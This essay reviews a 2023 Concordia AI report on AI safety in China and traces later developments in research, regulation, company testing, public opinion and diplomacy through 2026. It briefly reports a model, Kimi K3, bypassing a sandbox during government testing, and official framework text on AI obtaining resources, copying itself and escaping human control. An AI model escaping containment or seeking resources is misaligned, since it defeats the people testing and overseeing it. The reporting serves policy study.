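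In *从二阶防控到四阶规避* ("From second-order control to fourth-order avoidance"), Weng Chunlu (翁春露, 2025), a scholar at the Central Party School, applies the idea to AI. Weng uses the Chernobyl nuclear disaster as a metaphor for the kind of accident to prevent. He proposes safety thresholds, planning for worst cases and backup systems that keep working when something fails. Engineers at a Western AI company would recognise most of this. But Weng also wants to stop AI from passing heavy energy use and social breakdown on to later generations, so his bottom line covers much more than frontier risk.

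Chinese diplomats used the same language. Zhang Jun called safety "the bottom line that must be upheld" in the same Security Council speech in which he mentioned a stop button. Early in 2024, seven government departments included a passage on defining "red lines and bottom lines" for safety in a document promoting new industries, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #10*. The phrase could be useful in negotiations because Chinese officials already accept it, but people can agree that there should be a bottom line without agreeing on a particular test or limit.

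### Companies and the industry alliance

Concordia judged that Chinese AI companies had been largely passive in governing themselves on frontier risks. Many had published ethics principles from 2018 onwards, but these were general and did not address the safety of frontier models. Some companies described the safety measures, including RLHF, that they used for language models released in 2023. The tests they reported were mainly for truthfulness and toxic content rather than more dangerous capabilities.

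The word "passive" reflects a comparison with the United States. By autumn 2023, some leading American companies had committed to red-teaming (having people attack a model to find its weaknesses), rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and watermarks for AI-generated content. Several had also set up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety. These commitments were voluntary and might not be kept, but Chinese companies had made nothing equivalent.

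One possible reason is that Chinese companies already had to satisfy regulators before offering a chatbot to the public, so they had less to gain from voluntary promises and more reason to concentrate on the content that officials would check. Another is that their models were less capable, which made tests for extreme abilities seem less urgent. As late as January 2024, Sixth Tone reported it as progress that the best Chinese models had overtaken GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022. Jeffrey Ding added that companies anywhere may avoid discussing safety with competitors because it could reveal what their systems can do.

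Concordia had to rely mainly on what companies chose to publish. A company could have tested its models for dangerous capabilities without announcing it, and the 2024 edition still described internal practice as largely a "black box". The evidence therefore better supports the finding that companies disclosed little than the finding that they did little. But a foreign government deciding whether to trust Chinese developers could not easily tell which was the case. Chinese companies later signed commitments, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of them had fulfilled the ones they made at the 2024 summit in Seoul.

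State-backed organisations did more. Tse told the Carnegie Council that government-backed laboratories, unlike large technology companies and start-ups, were under no short-term pressure to build products or attract investors. He thought this partly explained why Shanghai AI Laboratory had become important in safety research.

China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) took the industry's first steps towards collective action. Founded in 2017 under the direction of four government departments, it includes leading companies and research institutions. On 27 September 2023 it announced a committee on safety and security governance, which would pass the industry's views to policymakers and support the development of safety platforms. On 8 October it announced a project, "Deep Alignment", saying that aligning AI with human values had become "increasingly urgent". The alliance began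 looking for partners, promised a practical guide to value alignment and said it would encourage tools for measuring how well aligned a model is.

Both projects involved the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a study from the American think tank IAPS, concludes that CAICT probably has a lot of influence over Chinese AI companies through its leading role in AIIA. Concordia's hope that the alliance could become a place for companies to agree on common standards was therefore realistic. But in October 2023 one project was two weeks old and the other less than four, so there were only announcements to go on. The committee's first safety benchmark, which Concordia described in 2024, was mostly about content and data security. It also tested whether a model would demand rights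 for itself or show "anti-humanity tendencies", which is closer to frontier risk but has little to do with whether the model could cause a catastrophe. By then Concordia was serving on the committee as deputy chief expert, so it was no longer writing about the alliance entirely as an outsider.

### What the Chinese public thought

Concordia was most cautious about public opinion. It said that data was scarce and that existing surveys were out of date, had few participants and often used imprecise questions. The surveys "weakly" suggested that most people expected AI to do more good than harm. One suggested that the public and AI scholars saw AGI as an existential risk but still wanted it developed. Concordia inferred that they thought the risks were controllable.

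The executive summary does not name that survey, but the description closely fits the one in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023). Zeng, who also signed the open letters, and Kang Sun collected 1,032 valid responses between May and July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. They used "strong AI" to mean both human-level AI and superintelligence. Their 13 questions covered whether strong AI was possible, when it might arrive, whether people should develop it, whether it posed an existential risk and whether it could live in harmony with humans. Among respondents, 68.41% saw an existential risk and 77.13% thought strong AI should be developed.

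If nearly everyone answered both questions, at least 45% of respondents must have held both views. This reveals little about the Chinese public, because Zeng and Sun posted the questionnaire online and shared it through WeChat, China's main messaging app, so people chose whether to take part. About 29% of respondents worked in AI research or development and another 27% in other natural sciences. The question about existential risk also did not distinguish between degrees of worry. Someone who put the chance of disaster at one in a thousand and someone who put it at one in two could both have said yes.

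The inference that respondents considered the risks controllable is doubtful. More than two-thirds thought strong AI could coexist harmoniously with humans, which supports the inference. But when Zeng and Sun asked people to describe the risks in their own words, the most common worry was that strong AI would be uncontrollable. Respondents may have favoured development for other reasons, since many did not expect strong AI before 2050 and many looked forward to higher productivity and an easier life.

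A more recent survey was available when Concordia wrote the report. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023), by Zeng and three colleagues, surveyed 566 people online shortly after the pause letter appeared. About 27% supported the pause as the letter proposed it, and almost 6% wanted to pause all research on large models. Another 31% were opposed, and 30% thought a pause would not work. Support among AI researchers was above 24%, slightly lower than in other fields, so the signatories had some support in their profession. Yet 86% of respondents expected large models to have a positive effect on society.

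Almost 91% of the same respondents wanted mandatory ethics, safety and governance rules for every large model used in public-facing services. The figure is high partly because the question mentioned no costs and did not say what the rules would require. This sample was not representative either, since 85% of the respondents had already used products based on large models. The two surveys are not fully independent evidence, because Zeng led both and had publicly supported the pause, although the results he published did not strongly support his position.

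Later surveys gave mixed results. In March 2024 the state-backed news outlet The Paper found that 63% of respondents thought AI's continued development might lead to a loss of control. Concordia pointed out that more than two-thirds of them were under 35 and that it was unclear what "loss of control" meant. The Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* of students at elite Chinese universities suggested much less concern, as the students ranked AI last among possible existential threats. People can consistently believe that AI might destroy humanity and that something else is more likely to do so first, so their answers depend heavily on whether pollsters ask about AI alone or in comparison with other dangers.

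## How the report was received and how its findings have held up

### The Bletchley summit

The summit produced the shared statement Concordia had hoped for, and Chinese scientists helped prepare for it. In October 2023, researchers from China, Europe and North America met at Ditchley Park in England for the first International Dialogue for AI Safety. Its conveners included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The participants concluded that AI might threaten humanity's existence within decades. According to Concordia AI, they wanted governments to register models above a certain level of capability, require outside audits and agree on red lines that, if crossed, would lead to a system's termination. They also proposed that governments and leading developers spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and governance.

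Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, spoke at the summit's opening session on 1 November and shared the stage with the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. He called for human control of AI and a larger role for developing countries, both themes of the Global AI Governance Initiative. China then signed the Bletchley Declaration with 27 other countries and the European Union. The signatories promised to support international research on frontier AI safety and continue their discussions, but the declaration did not require anyone to test models or withhold them. Sunak called China's signature "a good start".

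Tse attended, as did representatives of Alibaba, Tencent and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Tse handed out the report there, but it probably did not affect the outcome, because Wu was following positions that Xi had announced before the report came out.

### Reception and the sceptics' case

Most of what is known about the report's reception comes from Concordia. By May 2024 it had briefed more than a dozen organisations, including the Brookings Institution, Google DeepMind, the Frontier Model Forum and the Tony Blair Institute. It also listed coverage by Politico and Sixth Tone and a recommendation from Jeffrey Ding in his ChinAI newsletter. This is good evidence that the report reached people who work on AI policy, but not that it persuaded them.

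Sixth Tone based its January 2024 article largely on the report's findings and asked Ding for his view. He saw "substantial progress" on the risks of more powerful systems and gave some credit to laboratories and researchers as well as policymakers. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people care about AI risk, a post titled *new report on the state of ai safety in china* reproduced the executive summary and called the report "quite informative". The Carnegie Council went further in introducing its interview with Ng and Tse, saying that AI safety was much more advanced in China than people generally appreciated and that international coordination was "therefore quite possible". That conclusion does not follow, because a country can do good safety research and still refuse to coordinate. Concordia had been more careful, saying that successful cooperation depended on the choice of forum.

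Bill Drexel, the Washington analyst who suspected that China might be using safety talks to buy time, was commenting on the summit, not the report. But the argument he made to Henshall would make the report a weaker argument for cooperation even if every finding in it were correct. American diplomats had tried to separate shared problems such as climate change, space debris and biological risks from the wider rivalry, and they complained that China kept putting the rivalry first. The United States had meanwhile declared "something close to economic war" through its chip controls. Drexel argued that if Chinese leaders decided they could not keep up, they might favour strict international safety rules to slow the Americans down. Chinese officials would then make much the same speeches and sign much the same agreements whether or not Beijing feared the technology. Drexel also noted that Wu had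 defended the open release of models, which benefits China, and had alluded to the chip controls by asserting every nation's right to develop AI.

Sceptics draw a second argument from China's rules. Regulators had designed detailed tests for chatbots and used them to check political content, so a general reluctance to test models was not what kept them from testing for weapons. Sceptics therefore see the tests as better evidence of the government's priorities than its diplomacy.

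Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative answered the first argument by citing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the United States and the Soviet Union both supported while they were enemies. The treaty shows that rivals can cooperate on a narrow danger. It does less to address concerns about bad faith, because it relies on inspections in countries that promised not to build nuclear weapons, and no comparable system exists for AI models.

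Concordia's best evidence against the sceptics is material addressed to Chinese officials. In late 2023 Gao Wen, who had briefed Xi on AI in 2018, published two articles in Party newspapers. He wrote that AGI could lead to human extinction. Zhu Songchun raised the loss of control over AI in a speech to delegates of China's top political advisory body, and an engineer in a military legal affairs committee called loss of control a possible existential risk. Zhou, Ng and Tse reported all three cases. Like the scientists' earlier domestic speeches, these statements were unlikely to be a performance for foreigners because they were addressed to a Chinese audience. But they don't rebut the second argument, since they did not change what regulators tested.

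Something closer to a real test of the sceptics' theory came in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coordinated slowdown in the development of frontier AI. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the idea "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". A government that mainly wanted to use safety talks to gain time had good reason to encourage an American proposal to slow down, so the rejection counts against the simplest version of Drexel's theory. It also counts against the expectation that China would make large sacrifices for safety, because a coordinated slowdown would have restrained Chinese developers too.

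### Research since 2023

Concordia's finding that Chinese safety research was growing has held up well. Its list of leading groups shrank from thirteen to eleven in May 2024 because Concordia applied a stricter rule for inclusion. Five groups dropped out, Concordia merged two at Tsinghua University that had the same leader, and four joined, including one at ByteDance. Meanwhile, the average number of papers rose from about six a month to nearly fifteen.

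Some of the rise in papers may have come from researchers asking familiar questions about newer models. Concordia counted only papers on frontier systems, and the whole field was focusing more on large language models in those months. The list of eleven also included Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company.

The subjects of the papers are stronger evidence of change than their number. In 2023 Concordia found that Chinese evaluations generally ignored dangerous capabilities. By the following spring, Shanghai AI Laboratory had published a benchmark with questions on biological harm, chemical harm and cyberattacks. Tianjin University had one that tested for power-seeking, and Microsoft Research Asia and the University of Science and Technology of China had made a third on the misuse of AI in chemistry.

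EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives figures from Concordia's July 2026 edition. Concordia counted 57 papers in April 2026, compared with about 36 in June 2025, and identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities. Single-month counts are noisy, so comparisons with the earlier averages are only rough. Still, if Concordia's criteria stayed roughly the same, output had grown almost fourfold in two years.

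In a ChinaTalk essay cited by EconoTimes, Nick Corvino described independent safety researchers as having "basically no money". He blamed limited philanthropy, the small number of full-time jobs and rules on non-profit work that favour established institutions. No available figures show how much independent groups receive, but his account fits the funding gap Concordia found in 2023 and helps explain why universities dominate the list.

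### Whether regulators now use their tools

Concordia's claim that China could apply its regulatory tools to frontier risks has partly held up. Official documents soon began to describe these risks in detail, but detailed requirements have come more slowly.

The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, traces the change in wording across two versions of a safety framework that the CAC oversees. The first version, in September 2024, did not rule out that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A year later, the second version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

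Version 3.0 followed in September 2026. The 2024 text already covered loss of control, although Thorbecke (2026), in the Bloomberg Opinion column *The AI arms race has a new front*, described it as an addition to this version. The warning that AI could show a self-accelerating trend, which Thorbecke (2026) reported in an earlier column, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, may be newer.

The rules that companies must follow changed less. China issued no new binding regulations on frontier AI in the six months to May 2024, although at least 117 generative AI products had been registered by then. In 2025 officials released the final versions of the first national standards on AI security. Concordia's newsletter *AI Safety in China #21* reported that these still concentrated on current harms and that legislators were in no hurry to pass an AI law. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*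 (2025) had found that plans for technical standards included frontier risks. But when the authorities were building another safety benchmark in July 2026, Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, gave data leaks and hallucinations as examples of the concerns it would address.

Regulators also kept softening rules that companies found hard to follow, as they had with the "true and accurate" requirement in 2023. The final rules on AI companions ban virtual partners for minors but leave out requirements that industry would have struggled to carry out at scale, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, also from Concordia's newsletter.

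Concordia AI noted that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted in a report that AGI could escape control, but ranked the problem as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. Bottom-line thinking is supposed to rule out that reasoning, so officials may use the phrase without letting it decide their priorities.

The clearest support for Concordia's claim came in May 2026, when the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" among the risks. Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users are supposed to keep the final say over an agent's decisions. These are practical measures against loss of control, but they do less about misuse, since a developer could build good controls for an agent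 without finding out whether its model could help someone make a weapon.

TC260 also set up a working group on AI safety. Its chair, Shanghai AI Laboratory director Zhou Bowen, called for anticipating frontier risks at the group's first meeting in March, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. Zhou's laboratory evaluates models for frontier risks, so his appointment brings in some of the expertise that online content regulators lacked. Most of the vice-chairs come from bodies that work on network security, policing and information technology. CAICT has invited companies to register for its own 2026 round of safety assessments, according to *ChinAI #351*, but models do not have to pass these assessments before release.

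A new law could also cover models that companies use only internally, which the algorithm registry does not include. In August 2026 a foreign ministry official told a UN meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation, and officials later announced plans for legislation covering AI's full life cycle.

### What companies test

Concordia's description of Chinese companies as largely passive remained accurate for at least two years. In the months before May 2024, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Shanghai AI Laboratory explained how they had trained new models to follow human intentions and avoid harmful content, but reported no tests for frontier risks. Ant Group said nearly a fifth of its technical staff on large models worked on ethics, but Concordia could not verify this. AI Frontiers found that DeepSeek was missing from a second round of safety commitments in July 2025.

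SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, later looked for published safety results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that only 31 had results that the researchers could match to a specific model, and only nine of those had them by launch. Companies may have tested the others privately. The 3.6% figure is also a poor guide to the latest flagship models, because the count includes years when developers in any country rarely published such results. But even ordinary safety tests counted towards the 31, so at most 31 models had published results from tests for dangerous capabilities.

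In autumn 2026, Tencent published an 81-page system card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks, for its Hy4 model. It included independent evaluations of frontier risks, which Thorbecke called a first for a major Chinese AI company. That same autumn, DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. Concordia had found these kinds of tests missing in 2023. But both companies had the tests done voluntarily, which is weaker protection than evaluations a regulator can demand.

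Companies also began to treat the release of a model as a safety decision. Zhipu carried out security reviews and published the weights of GLM 5.3 in stages, while Alibaba kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship closed. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro less capable of carrying out cyberattacks. Its earlier model, Kimi K3, had bypassed a sandbox, an isolated testing environment, at the British government's AI Security Institute in August. Controlling releases matters because Chinese researchers easily stripped safeguards from open models in 2023.

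More testing does not mean that the models have become safer. Concordia AI now runs a platform that evaluates frontier models, and in May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, after a new version of the platform came out, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold. Concordia AI has also worked with Shanghai AI Laboratory on the lab's framework for managing frontier risks, so it now helps shape some of the practices its reports assess.

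### China's position abroad

Chinese leaders still speak of keeping AI under human control, a theme Concordia emphasised in 2023. Premier Li Qiang spoke at Davos in January 2024 of red lines that AI must not cross, and China co-sponsored the first UN General Assembly resolution on AI that March. In July 2026 Xi became the first Chinese president to attend the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where he said that AI should "always remain under human control".

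Officials have been less consistent about the misuse of AI for weapons. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reported that the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned of it at the same conference in July 2025. But a later government white paper on arms control covered only the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals, which have both civilian and military uses, and not biological weapons or cyberattacks.

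In February 2025 Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment considers it mainly a way to represent China abroad. It gives foreign safety institutes a Chinese organization to talk to, but unlike them, it does not appear to be designed for testing models.

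Concordia's view that cooperation would depend on choosing the right forum needs some qualification, because China still says it prefers the UN but has accepted many other settings for talks. It issued a joint statement on AI with France in May 2024, began a dialogue on AI with the United States in Geneva that month, and held its first AI dialogue with Britain in 2025. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for communicating about incidents. The channel could be useful in an emergency even if the two governments agree on little else. After talks with Xi in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but did not explain what those would be.

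China has also tried to build institutions of its own. It proposed a global AI cooperation organisation in July 2025, and by September 2026 Singapore was considering an invitation to join a China-led AI bloc. Ng had expected such parallel efforts if other countries excluded China, but they have appeared even though Britain, France and the United States included it.
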